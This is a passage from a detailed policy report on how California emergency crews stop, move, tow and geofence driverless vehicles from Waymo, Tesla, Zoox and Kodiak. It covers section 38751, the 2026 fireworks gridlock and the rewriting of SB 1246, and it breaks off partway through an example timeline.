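The most drastic method is to cut the power. On the Jaguar, a crew removes sections of two cables in the 12-volt system. On a Tesla, it cuts out a section of the "first responder loop", a low-voltage cable that keeps the main battery connected, then cuts a cable to the low-voltage battery and waits two minutes. This makes sense in a fire or when freeing a trapped passenger, but it can mean that a car somebody could have driven away needs a tow truck, because the Jaguar, for example, cannot shift out of Park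 without 12-volt power. On the Cybercab, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), cutting low-voltage power also disables the outside microphones and speakers, so the crew has to find another way to talk to the company. A crew that may want the car moved should therefore try to have it moved before cutting anything.

### Moving a vehicle from a distance

An official who wants a car moved tells the operator where it should go. A remote driver needs a much better connection than a remote assistant does, because the driver must have live video with very little lag and be able to brake immediately. In both cases the company keeps control of the vehicle, which needs power, working sensors and a mobile signal.

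In 2023, San Francisco crews sometimes waited five to ten minutes for a car to move even after reaching the company, or gave up waiting. The systems have changed since then, so waits may be shorter now.

Under Tesla's plan, remote movement is the first thing to try when a car is in the road or a dangerous position. The plan doesn't specify whether Tesla's representative steers the car or gives the software a destination, which affects what a crew can ask for. Either method may work for sending the car to the next junction, but moving it back four feet while keeping it off a hose needs fine control, and probably someone on the ground watching the wheels.

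Kodiak, which equips lorries to drive themselves, has taken a middle course by hiring Vay, a Berlin company, to supply remote driving at low speeds, for example through roadworks. The remote driver directs the lorry using a steering wheel and a screen, while Kodiak's software keeps overall control, according to EVMagz. In *Kodiak Robotics Teams Up With Remote Driving Specialist Vay*, Kodiak's chief technology officer described the arrangement to Transport Topics as a human backup for low-speed situations, not high-speed ones. Clearing a lane for an ambulance would fit that description. If the software can still overrule the driver, though, it may block a manoeuvre that an officer considers safe, such as mounting a kerb.

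### A responder at the wheel

In a car with ordinary controls, a police officer or firefighter can drive it out of the way, but the company normally has to unlock the controls first. Waymo's procedure for the Jaguar runs as follows:

1. Call the hotline, or press one of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel to start a call inside the car.
2. Identify yourself and ask Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode. On the hotline, also give the number plate or location.
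3. Follow the staff's instructions, which may include an identity check.
4. Try to change gear. If the gears respond, the car is out of autonomous mode.

Tesla lets a responder drive the Model Y only if a company representative can't move the car remotely. The responder must be in uniform and hold a badge or other official ID up to a camera on the pillar between the front and rear doors. Once the representative has checked the ID and granted access, the responder presses the brake to wake the car, selects a gear on the touchscreen or the overhead console, and drives. Tesla recommends that people who have never driven one of its cars learn the controls first, but few responders will be able to do that at the scene of a fire.

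The responder then has full control and may need only seconds to move the car. Getting permission takes longer and requires an answered call, a working low-voltage battery and presumably a data connection through which the company can unlock the car. The crew therefore still depends on the company's staffing and the mobile network, even though the car has a steering wheel. This method also fails after many crashes, because deployed airbags disable the Jaguar's electric drive and rule out driving the Tesla.

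San Francisco's crews have had mixed results. They moved several Waymo cars themselves during the December 2025 blackout, but the mayor's complaint about the July 2026 fireworks included reports of overrides not working properly.

The problem extends beyond San Francisco. The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news summaries, reports that TechCrunch used public records, body camera footage and interviews to document six incidents in which first responders had to intervene with Waymo cars. Six is a minimum, and Waymo has not disclosed a total for the ten cities where it was operating, or how often its roadside staff dealt with a car before an emergency crew had to.

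### Whether California requires a manual override

Section 38751 doesn't require a company to fit an override. The clause covers vehicles "equipped with an override system in the vehicle", which implies that some have none. It identifies the system by reference to section 38750, the state's general statute on autonomous vehicles, so any duty to install one would have to come from there. The California DMV also allowed for vehicles without manual driving controls when it explained its 2026 rules. It defined "manual intervention" to include a human driving a vehicle that has controls, and support from a remote driver for a vehicle that doesn't.

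A company that removes the steering wheel and pedals, and puts nothing in their place, does not have to give crews access to an override or train them to use it. Yet these are the vehicles that crews are least able to move. The Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel, and according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only the company's remote operators or its staff at the scene can switch off autonomous mode. Zoox still has to provide the voice device and a qualified operator. But if "or" does give companies a choice, nothing in the section would guarantee that a crew could get a Zoox vehicle moved under its own power.

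A driverless vehicle without a steering wheel can still have a manual override. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, normally has no steering wheel or pedals. That month, two riders posted videos of a joystick on its touchscreen, with buttons to stop and to sound the horn. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) reports that neither rider could move the car with it. Responders can apparently get access by calling Tesla and showing a badge. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* quotes Tesla's instructions, according to which a working Cybercab can in some situations "be manually moved with onboard vehicle controls".

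If Tesla ran the Cybercab in California without an operator on board, the joystick would seem to fit the ordinary meaning of an override that lets "someone physically present" move the vehicle. Tesla would then have to give police and firefighters access and training. Tesla might argue that the reference to section 38750 covers only conventional controls. Either way, the joystick undermines the argument that requiring an override would force companies to bring back the steering wheel. However, the joystick depends on a touchscreen that doesn't respond without low-voltage power.

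The clause grants override access to "law enforcement and firefighters", a narrower group than the "emergency response officials" who may use the telephone line. A private ambulance crew stuck behind a Waymo car has no right to the override under this clause, although it can ask the operator for permission to move the car.

It is also unclear from the clause whether a company "provides access" if crews must first ask for it. An identity check lasting a few seconds probably fits the wording. But it is hard to see how a company has given access "in case of emergency" if an officer spends 50 minutes on hold. In December 2025, a San Francisco dispatcher spent most of 50 minutes on hold.

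### Pushing and towing

When a vehicle can't move under its own power, or nobody can authorise it to, the crew has to push it or call a tow truck. Both are harder with an electric car, because turning the wheels can turn the motor, which then generates current and may overheat.

To move a Model Y a short distance, the crew asks Tesla to release the wheels by shifting the car into Neutral or turning on Tow Mode, and then pushes it. Tow Mode needs low-voltage power, and it turns off and applies the parking brake if the car rolls faster than 5 mph. If the airbags have deployed and Tow Mode won't engage, the wheels must not turn, so a tow crew has to slide skates or small dollies under them.

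The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a tow crew may have to turn the front tyres by hand to line it up. If the low-voltage battery is flat, an ordinary 12-volt jumper pack won't revive it, because the system runs at 48 volts. Tesla's guide tells crews to keep all four wheels off the ground during transport, but in places it mentions only the rear wheels, even though the motor drives the front ones. The stricter instruction is clearly the one to follow.

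To tow a Zoox vehicle, which weighs 5,842 pounds (2,650 kg), a crew both checks the indicator lights and calls Zoox to confirm that autonomous mode is off. The crew then chocks two wheels, attaches straps to the suspension's control arms, puts skates under all four tyres, removes the chocks and winches the vehicle onto a flatbed. The skates are necessary because even Zoox's staff at the scene cannot release the electronic parking brake.

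All this can easily take longer than the emergency allows, even before counting the wait for a suitable truck, so Waymo and Zoox permit rougher methods. Waymo tells crews that in an emergency, for example if they can't reach the company, they may use "appropriate means" to clear the road, though this will probably damage the sensors. Zoox accepts the use of push bumpers, the reinforced bars on the front of many police cars, when none of its staff are available to help.

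### Four companies' procedures

The table compares three robotaxi companies with Kodiak, whose driverless highway service was still only planned in late October 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

| Step | Waymo: Jaguar I-PACE, March 2025 | Zoox: robotaxi, September 2025 | Tesla: Model Y, April 2026, and Cybercab, June 2026 | Kodiak: lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that it won't drive off | Look for an open door or the "P" for Park, or call | Indicators unlit, orange or purple; call before towing | Model Y: hazard lights flash at twice the normal rate. Both: wait for Tesla to confirm | Amber beacons flash |
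| Stop it without the company's help | Open a door and keep it open | Only Zoox can end autonomous mode | Cage it, chock it and keep a door open | Turn off the "Clear to Launch" switch on the driver's side of the cab |
| Details to give on the phone | Name, agency, vehicle number, plate and location | Plate and location | Model Y: name, agency, badge number, plate or vehicle identification number, and location | Name, agency, badge number, truck number, location and reason |
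| Get it moved | Staff authorise the responder to drive, or roadside staff move it | Under its own power if possible; otherwise tow | Model Y: Tesla moves it, or a responder drives after a badge check. Cybercab: Tesla helps a responder push or move it after a badge check | The Command Center guides the crew and helps with towing |
| If that fails | Flatbed, or any suitable means in an emergency | Flatbed with skates, or push bumpers | Tow with all four wheels off the ground | Tow with help from the Command Center |

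The most worrying difference is in what the lights mean. On a Model Y, hazard lights flashing at the normal rate can mean the car is dropping off a passenger and is about to leave, while rapid flashing means autonomous mode is off. A Waymo car flashes its hazards whenever it has pulled over or stopped for a long time. On the Zoox, a green light means the car is driving itself, though a firefighter might reasonably think it means the car is safe to approach. Flashing amber on a Kodiak truck means it cannot restart without the company's permission, but flashing amber on the Zoox headlights is only a general caution to other road users.

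### Whether crews should be able to take control without asking

The main argument for direct control is that it saves time. An officer beside the car can see the hose, the stretcher and the gap, and shouldn't have to describe them to someone in another city. The company's help is also likely to be slowest when many crews need it at once, such as during a blackout or after a large public event. MarketScale's *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin*, an article on a trade site, adds that a human driver was also the fleet's usual means of recovery, and that whatever replaces the driver has to work during a collision, a power loss or a network outage. A remote operator can't help without at least some power and a network.

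The usual objection is misuse. When American regulators discussed letting police disable driverless cars some years ago, many of the experts at their meetings warned that hackers and terrorists could exploit the same tools, the NZ Herald reported, citing Reuters. A remote control for a whole fleet would be dangerous if an attacker gained access to it. A switch inside one vehicle carries much less risk, because an impostor has to be there to use it and can affect only that vehicle.

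The objection also applies more to driving a car than to stopping it. Anyone can already stop many of these cars by standing in front of them or opening a door, so a clearly marked stop switch would add little to what a prankster can do. Letting anyone dressed as a responder drive the car away would make theft easier and could put a passenger in serious danger. These are good reasons to let crews stop a car without an identity check but require one before they drive it. Tesla's badge check follows this pattern, although it would exclude a plain-clothes officer without identification to hand, and it depends on a camera, a connection and an employee who can recognise a genuine badge.

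Passengers complicate stopping or moving a vehicle even when the responder is genuine. Waymo tells crews to look inside or call to find out whether anyone is on board. Zoox asks them to treat people in the vehicle as riders, not company representatives. Someone has to tell the rider why a stranger is getting into the front seat or why the car is reversing, and the company's voice link is useful for that even if the crew does the driving. Riders may also have their own control. The Cybercab has a Stop button between its ceiling lights that, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, requests an immediate pull-over and connects the rider to support. The button wouldn't help a rider move the car out of a fire engine's path.

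Section 38751 does not address liability. If a firefighter driving in manual mode hits a parked car, the city may face a claim it would have avoided if the company had moved its own vehicle. If a remote operator follows an officer's direction and runs over someone's foot, each side can blame the other. Tesla disclaims responsibility for damage during transport, including damage from the dollies that its own instructions call for. These risks don't justify leaving a car in front of an ambulance, but uncertainty about who pays could make a cautious officer hesitate. A short rule protecting crews who act reasonably would remove most of that uncertainty.

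The main practical constraint may be whether crews have been trained. Waymo says on its first responder page that it has trained more than 35,000 first responders from over 150 agencies in person. It has also created a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association for police, fire, ambulance and tow crews. The course takes about 30 minutes, according to *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*.

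Half an hour is a reasonable time to learn one company's procedures, but the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 interaction plans from 16 companies, including separate ones for Torc's older and newer trucks and for Zoox's robotaxi and test fleet. At 30 minutes per company, a Texas firefighter would need eight hours to learn them all, and would have to keep up as they changed. Crews would struggle to remember 16 procedures in an emergency. If every driverless vehicle had the same stop switch in the same place, and the same light to show that the switch had worked, crews would have far less to learn. Companies could keep their different procedures for the rarer cases in which a responder has to drive.

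## Clearing vehicles from an emergency area

A crew at a building fire needs a way to move the car in front of it and also wants the rest of the fleet to stay out of the surrounding streets. It can't phone the company about each car that arrives, so Section 38751 lets an official send one instruction for the whole fleet, called an emergency geofencing message. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a vehicle's software uses to decide where it may drive.

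### Who may send a message, and when

Any emergency response official, from a dispatcher to a firefighter in the street, may send a message closing an area to driverless vehicles. The section doesn't require a superior's approval, so one patrol officer could legally close several blocks to every driverless fleet in the city. Agencies will probably send their messages through the dispatch centre, because two officers at the same fire could otherwise give a company different boundaries and end times.

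The rule applies only in an emergency, which the text on FindLaw defines as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A gas leak qualifies, as would a crowd crush at a parade, but a planned parade alone does not.

Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), an online article, lists construction zones and planned events among the triggers in the DMV's regulations. That seems to conflict with the department's adopted definition of an emergency, which follows the statute's. The list may come from the draft definition. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department abandoned that draft after commenters complained that it didn't match the statute's definition.

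### Stating the place and the duration

An official can identify the place by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and can use any commonly available means of communication, presumably including telephone and email. This makes the power easy to use in a hurry, but an address doesn't show how large an area the cars must avoid. If a dispatcher reports a fire at a junction and gives no boundary, the company has to guess. Naming the streets on each side, or a centre and a radius, would be safer.

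The message must also include an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, which an official can extend where necessary. The section doesn't cover ending a restriction early. Presumably the agency can do so by telling the company, since there is no reason to keep cars out after a false alarm, and otherwise the restriction ends when its time runs out.

The lapse of the restriction is the more dangerous part. If an official sets a one-hour restriction for a fire that burns for three hours, they have to remember to extend it while running the incident, or cars may return while hoses are still across the road. If the extension arrives after the restriction has lapsed, the company can probably treat it as a new message and take another two minutes to act on it. A company could choose to call the agency ten minutes before the restriction ends to ask whether it should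 be extended.

### Enrolling an agency

An agency first notifies the company that it wants to send messages. The company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to give officials everything they need to send them and to prepare to receive and respond to them. The agency has to repeat this with each company whose vehicles drive in its area.

It isn't clear whether an official can send a valid message before enrolment is complete. The section gives officials the power to send messages without mentioning enrolment as a condition, and a company that has taken an official's phone call has clearly received a message. A company could reply that this reading makes the 30 days pointless. Allowing messages before enrolment fits the words better, but an agency that relied on that reading might not reach anyone who knew what to do with the message.

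An agency that gave notice on 1 July 2026, the day the section took effect, might have had to wait until mid-August. Companies could have enrolled agencies voluntarily before then.

The statute does not specify a data format, and it is unclear which formats companies accept. If a dispatcher describes the area by phone, somebody then has to draw it on a map and may mishear a street name. The Common Alerting Protocol, which American agencies already use for public warnings, would be a suitable standard. Its alerts can include a polygon or a circle and an expiry time, and it has separate message types for updates, cancellations and acknowledgements. An acknowledgement would record when the company received the message, which is when its two minutes begin. If every company accepted the same format, a dispatcher could draw the area once and send it to all of them.

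### Turning the message into a routing restriction

However the message arrives, the company has to do roughly the following:

1. Convert the stated place into a boundary on its map.
2. Mark the roads inside as closed until the stated time.
3. Find the cars inside the boundary, and those whose routes would cross it.
4. Send the cars inside a route out, and send the others a route round.
5. Stop accepting pick-ups and drop-offs in the area, and find new drop-off points for passengers already on their way there.

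Most of the work of clearing an emergency area resembles what a robotaxi company does every day when a road closes. Waymo's staff can mark lanes as closed, ask a car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider, according to a company blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown*. Waymo's order to park during the December blackout shows that it can instruct many cars at once, but the same order here would leave cars inside the emergency area.

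The first step is the hardest to judge from outside because, as Live in the Future points out, Waymo has not publicly explained whether its systems can pass coordinates they receive directly to the software that routes the fleet. If an employee has to draw the boundary by hand, two minutes is enough for one fire but may not be enough for six messages during an earthquake.

### What the two-minute limit covers

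Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. The section sets no deadline for the cars themselves to leave.

Summaries often blur this distinction. Live in the Future says at the top of its article that vehicles must clear the area within 120 seconds, although it describes the duty correctly a few lines later. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) says a proposed federal bill would require "compliance" with geofence requests within two minutes, which could mean either duty. Even the California DMV's announcement describes the two-minute duty accurately in one place but says elsewhere that any vehicle inside the zone "must exit", with possible permit action if it doesn't.

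An example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose a message arrives at 20:00:00 and the company sends its order at 20:02:00, the last permitted moment. The order immediately reaches a car inside the area, 600 metres by road from the edge.

| Speed of traffic | Time to drive 600 metres | Car leaves the area at |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.2 minutes | 20:03:12 |
| 15 km/h | 2.4 minutes | 20:04:24 |
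| 5 km/h | 7.2 minutes | 20:09:12 |
| 1 km/h | 36 minutes | 20:38:00 |
| Stationary | No limit | When the traffic clears or somebody tows it |

The company meets the limit in every row, but at 5 km/h a car is still in the crew's way more than nine minutes after the message. If the company sent the order within ten seconds, the car would leave earlier, at 20:07:22, but traffic causes most of the delay.

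A quick order does more to keep other cars out. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that was well outside the area when the message arrived could be deep inside it before the company had to act.

The Grant Avenue fire during the December blackout was close to a real test of the section, which was not yet in force. After the dispatchers' two warnings, the two-minute rule would have required the companies to send orders to their cars by 5:34 and 5:39 p.m. Orders sent on time might have kept other cars away, but they would not have freed a car that was already stuck.

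It is less clear when the two minutes start than when they end. If an official phones in the message and spends ten minutes on hold, the company can argue that it hasn't received anything yet. The separate duty to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds should prevent this. Together, the two limits allow two and a half minutes from when the call reaches the company, plus the time it takes to dictate the message. An email to the address the company supplied at enrolment has arguably been received when it reaches the inbox, even if nobody is monitoring it.

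A car with no mobile signal raises a similar doubt. The company has probably "issued direction" once it sends the order, even if the car never receives it. But the company would have a weak case if it could see that the order had not reached the car and did nothing more.

### Why the DMV changed "avoidance area"

The California DMV's first draft banned driving in an avoidance area. After commenters objected that the draft went beyond section 38751, the DMV instead required companies to direct their fleets away from the area. Under the definition it adopted, that direction applies for the period an official sets, plus any extension.

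The objection probably came from companies. They had the most to lose from the draft, because a single car stuck behind a bus would have put its company in breach. The department attributes the objection only to "stakeholder comments", although it names the autonomous vehicle industry as the source when explaining its changes to the rules on remote staff. Vehicle and technology manufacturers attended the public hearing in San Francisco on 10 June 2025, but so did local transport agencies and consumer and privacy advocates.

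The objection was correct as a reading of the statute. Not punishing a company for traffic it can't control is also sensible policy, and a strict deadline for leaving might tempt it to have cars mount kerbs or push through a crowd. But a company can now comply fully with an order that its cars can't carry out, and the section doesn't require it to report back. Requiring the company to tell the agency which cars remained inside the area, and where, would have been a modest addition. Crews could then have gone straight to those cars, and regulators would have had a record of how long clearing the area took.

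### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

San Francisco's fireworks show on the Golden Gate Bridge that night drew a far larger crowd than expected, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Mayor Lurie had encouraged spectators to walk, cycle, or use public transport or ride-hailing services. The bridge closure added to the traffic, much of which had to pass through the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge with few ways in or out.

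Waymo's cars were struggling with the growing traffic and crowds before the July 4 show began, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). By the end of the show, some had stopped in traffic lanes, and shuttles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, were trapped in the jam. Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a long line of stalled Waymo cars blocked Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio. Drivers near the Marina District reported being at a standstill after 1:30 a.m., according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* (2026).

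The number of Waymo cars that got stuck is not public. One witness told ABC7 San Francisco that he saw about 20 (*July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). According to the caption of a photograph published by KQED, more than 30 blocked parking for hours in a single parking area. The two counts may include some of the same cars. Waymo referred to "several" vehicles and declined to say how many had problems or how many its staff had to move by hand.

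Waymo blamed extreme congestion. It said many of its cars drove away once traffic eased, while others ran out of charge as they idled and had to be towed. In a statement published in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, the company added that unplanned road closures had contributed and that it had worked closely with the city's Emergency Operations Center to resolve the problems. Underscore SF's *SF's Fleet of Self-Driving Cars Prove Their Biggest Ops Are Fireworks* cites an SFGate account that Waymo had apparently missed the closures.

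By 9 p.m., 66 per cent of Uber's drivers going through the Presidio were moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, which the company counts as gridlock. Uber told the city's supervisors that this was twice as bad as on the Saturday of Fleet Week, the city's naval festival, the previous October. Uber used these figures to blame its competitor Waymo for the congestion, but they measure only how slow the traffic was. One passenger told KQED that her bus, some way east of the Presidio, moved less than a block in 45 minutes while drivers ignored traffic laws and nobody directed them. The city's transport agency apologised and admitted that its system could not handle the crowd.

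Driverless cars can still make a jam like this worse than the same number of ordinary cars would. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, had told the supervisors in March that when the first driverless car in a line can't determine how to proceed, the rest stop behind it. A human driver would try to get round a stalled car or turn back, and could push it to the kerb, whereas a driverless car with a flat battery stays in the lane until somebody comes for it.

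Many people in the area lost mobile service, which may have made matters worse. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Both explanations are plausible, especially after what happened in December, but Waymo has not confirmed that its cars lost their connections or that its assistants fell behind.

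Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things that led to a bad night". That seems about right, since the crowd and the closed bridge would have caused a long jam even without driverless cars. The stalled cars then blocked some of the few roads out.

Two Waymo cars also drove into lit fireworks elsewhere in the city. In North Beach, a car with passengers tipped over a firework, which shot projectiles at cars, homes and people on the pavement. In Potrero, an empty car caught fire, and the fire department and other city authorities had to remove it. Waymo reported no injuries in either case. A geofencing message could hardly have prevented these incidents, because a firework in a junction is dangerous for only seconds and the driving software has to recognise it.

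### Whether anyone sent a geofencing message that night

No official source confirms that anyone issued a message that night. The reports by KQED, ABC7 San Francisco and Gazetteer SF don't mention one. Neither do the published extracts from Lurie's letter, though he would have had good reason to complain if Waymo had ignored one. Live in the Future says that nobody issued one that night and that nobody had done so by about 21 July, but it gives no source. It is probably right about that night. However, Waymo was in contact with the Emergency Operations Center, and an official there could have phoned the company to ask it to keep its cars away, which might have counted as a message.

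There is therefore no basis for saying that Waymo broke the two-minute rule on 4 July. The deadline applied only if someone sent a message, and cars stuck in an area are not evidence that an order was late. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked the emergency management, fire and transport departments how driverless vehicles had affected emergency response that night. SFCTA's *Executive Director's Report* (2026) records that Supervisor Sherrill called for a hearing before Fleet Week in October. The departments' logs could show whether anyone sent a message.

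The city also probably could not have used the power early enough. A fireworks show is planned, so the crowd alone was not an emergency. Gridlock that kept ambulances out would have been a much stronger case, but by then a message would have ordered cars to leave on roads where traffic had stopped, and it might have had to travel over a failing mobile network. The message could still have stopped more cars from arriving. To prevent the jam, the city needed another way to keep the fleet out beforehand.

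### Fleet Week and planned closures

San Francisco did that three months later, for Fleet Week in October 2026, when transport officials restricted Waymo and Zoox across a large part of the Marina District, the Embarcadero and all of the Presidio, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. Viktoriya Wise, who directs the transport agency's streets division, said the decision came from "lessons learned" on 4 July. The city had never geofenced Fleet Week before, although it commonly geofences other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival.

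This was almost certainly not an emergency geofencing message. Officials announced it days ahead for a scheduled event, and the city presumably relied on the companies to cooperate, since it has little authority of its own over where they drive. The restriction may also have been looser than a full closure. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) describes a ban on passenger pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, with much of the Embarcadero off limits. A ban on stopping would still let cars drive through, whereas an emergency message tells them to stay out. No confirmed use of the emergency power has emerged since July.

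Planned closures disrupt people's travel more than short emergency closures usually do. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping driverless vehicles away from major events could work for a while but not permanently, because a hospital technician still has to get to work and a janitor still has to get home at night. San Francisco expanded public transport for Fleet Week at the same time, which gave some of those people another way to travel. Passengers would have no advance notice of an emergency closure, so a company that receives a message also has to tell them promptly where they can get out.

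## Removing a stalled vehicle that blocks emergency crews

A car that has already stalled at a fire still has to be removed, even if the rest of the fleet is kept away. If the remote operator can't move it and the crew can't drive or tow it, someone from the company needs to come, but section 38751 doesn't require the company to send anyone. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) presented the case of the League of California Cities, which represents the state's city governments, and warned that local emergency staff could be left to deal with the vehicle themselves.

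Companies send workers to retrieve stalled vehicles, as Waymo did after the December 2025 blackout. But *SB 1246* (2026), the California Senate Transportation Committee's analysis for legislators, reported that little was known about Waymo's roadside workers, including how many there were, how fast they usually arrived and whether Waymo employed them directly.

Senate Bill 1246 will require companies to send a "local incident technician" from 1 July 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. State senator Dave Cortese of San Jose wrote it, and SEIU California, part of the Service Employees International Union, sponsored it. Legislators rewrote the bill several times, and many descriptions of it are out of date. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1246* (2026), reproduces the final text, but its summary lists a staffing ratio and a compulsory override that are not in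 the law.

### How the bill changed between March and September 2026

The March version of the bill required a technician to be at the scene within 10 minutes of a crash or a responder's request. Companies needed one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis, and every commercial driverless vehicle needed an emergency steering wheel that responders could reach. All remote staff and technicians had to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. A vehicle blocking a lane had to be gone within 5 minutes of detection if it could drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed a technician or a tow truck. The City of Los Angeles (2026) called the bill "timely" in a resolution and noted that three violations would be grounds for suspending or revoking a company's permit.

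Cortese loosened the bill in May. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the amendments replaced the 10-minute rule with a duty to dispatch a technician immediately and have one at the scene within 20 minutes at least 90 per cent of the time. They also changed the ratio to one remote worker for every five robotaxis.

The Assembly cut the most from the bill. By June, the bill let the DMV set the maximum arrival time and called for an override that could disable the vehicle or put it in neutral, with no mention of a steering wheel. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) recommended dropping the staffing ratio, the California licence and the 5-minute rule. It also proposed replacing the maximum arrival time with guidelines and counting the 30 minutes from when an official requests a technician.

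Legislators cut the bill further over the summer. The July version still let city attorneys sue over any breach of a company's permit, according to the California Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The final text drops that provision and no longer requires any vehicle to have an override. The Assembly passed the bill 65–11 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 28–7 the next day.

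| Subject | March 2026 | May 2026 amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | At the scene within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch; there within 20 minutes in 90% of cases | Immediate dispatch; DMV guidelines on arrival times |
| Remote staff | One for every three robotaxis | One for every five | No ratio, but staff must be able to respond immediately |
| Manual override | Emergency steering wheel in every commercial vehicle | System to disable the vehicle or put it in neutral | Not compulsory |
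| Location and licence | All remote staff and technicians in the US with California licences | Unchanged | Remote drivers only: in the US, with a licence valid in California |
| Ordinary lane blockage | Cleared within 5 or 30 minutes | Unchanged | No time limit |
| Blocking an emergency | Up to $10,000, with no minimum duration | Unchanged | Up to $10,000 after 30 minutes |

### What companies must do from July 2028

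A company will have to dispatch a technician immediately at the request of an emergency response official or a 911 centre. It will also have to do so when it is notified, "electronically or otherwise", of an incident that leaves a vehicle immobilised, blocking traffic or emergency access, creating a hazard or needing help on the spot. The technician must have the authority to deal with officials on the company's behalf and be able to move or tow the vehicle.

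The duty to act on notice could be very broad. A car that reports its own stop seems to give the company electronic notice, so the duty may begin before anyone telephones. Read literally, the duty might have required Waymo to send a technician to most of the 1,593 long stops during the December blackout, although nearly all of them ended without one. The law doesn't define "immobilized", and a court would probably exclude a car briefly waiting for advice. But a company that always waits for firefighters to complain before sending anyone would risk breaching the duty.

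More people will be able to ask for a technician than can clearly use the powers in section 38751. For technician requests, the law expressly counts public traffic control and parking enforcement staff as emergency response officials, so San Francisco's parking control officers will be able to make them. It is unclear whether those officers can also send a geofencing message, because section 38751 keeps its old definition.

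The law also restricts who can work as a technician. At first, technicians had to be employees of the manufacturer or of a contractor with at least 50 technicians, even if a small towing firm was closer to the car. In July, the Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee called this restriction "seemingly arbitrary". Legislators then added a second option for contractors that use a tow operator under agreement with the highway patrol, local police or a transport agency. The wording is clumsy because it seems to require a contractor between the manufacturer and the tow operator, but the change should let more local firms do the work.

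For commercial vehicles without a steering wheel, pedals and an override, remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as directed, or turn it off and keep it still. The "or" raises the same doubt as in section 38751, but here, if the vehicle can't be relocated remotely, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator, as the official requests. The DMV may not permit deployment of a vehicle that doesn't comply, which gives a company like Zoox a strong reason to make remote movement work.

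Several other duties address problems from the blackout and the July 2026 fireworks:

- **Fleet failures.** If a shared system fails and may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency response, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected vehicles are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to any it can't recover remotely.
- **Remote support.** The company must secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that its own planning identifies. Remote staff must be able to respond immediately to every request for support, unless a wider telecoms failure outside the company's control cuts off the vehicle.
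- **Geofencing messages.** The company must acknowledge each message within two minutes, which gives the agency proof that it arrived.
- **Records.** Every quarter, the company must give the DMV its records of technicians' response times and of how it handled obstructions and officials' requests. The DMV must publish summary statistics for each manufacturer.

The July committee had worried that a failure affecting only a few cars would flood dispatchers with notices. The final definition therefore covers only failures that affect, or are likely to affect, a "substantial number" of the company's vehicles in one area. The failure must also arise from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. A company would have a weak case for arguing that a power cut is none of these on a night like the one in December, when the cars' shared software sent more requests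 than Waymo's staff could answer.

The law does less to simplify the procedures that crews must learn. The Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training, which sets standards for police training in California, will write uniform guidelines for companies' override training, certify the training materials and develop a voluntary course for police officers. Neither the guidelines nor the course requires all companies to put the stop switch in the same place.

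### When the 30-minute clock starts

Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, describes the penalty as applying to vehicles that block responders for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes it similarly. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician, so time spent blocking the crew before that request doesn't count.

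A robotaxi that stops beside a house fire could block the lane that a second fire engine needs.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | The car stops and reports that it is stuck |
| 18:03 | A fire officer reaches a remote assistant through the car's voice device |
| 18:08 | The assistant can't move the car, and the officer asks for a technician |
| 18:09 | The company dispatches one |
| 18:34 | The technician arrives |
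| 18:37 | The technician drives the car away |

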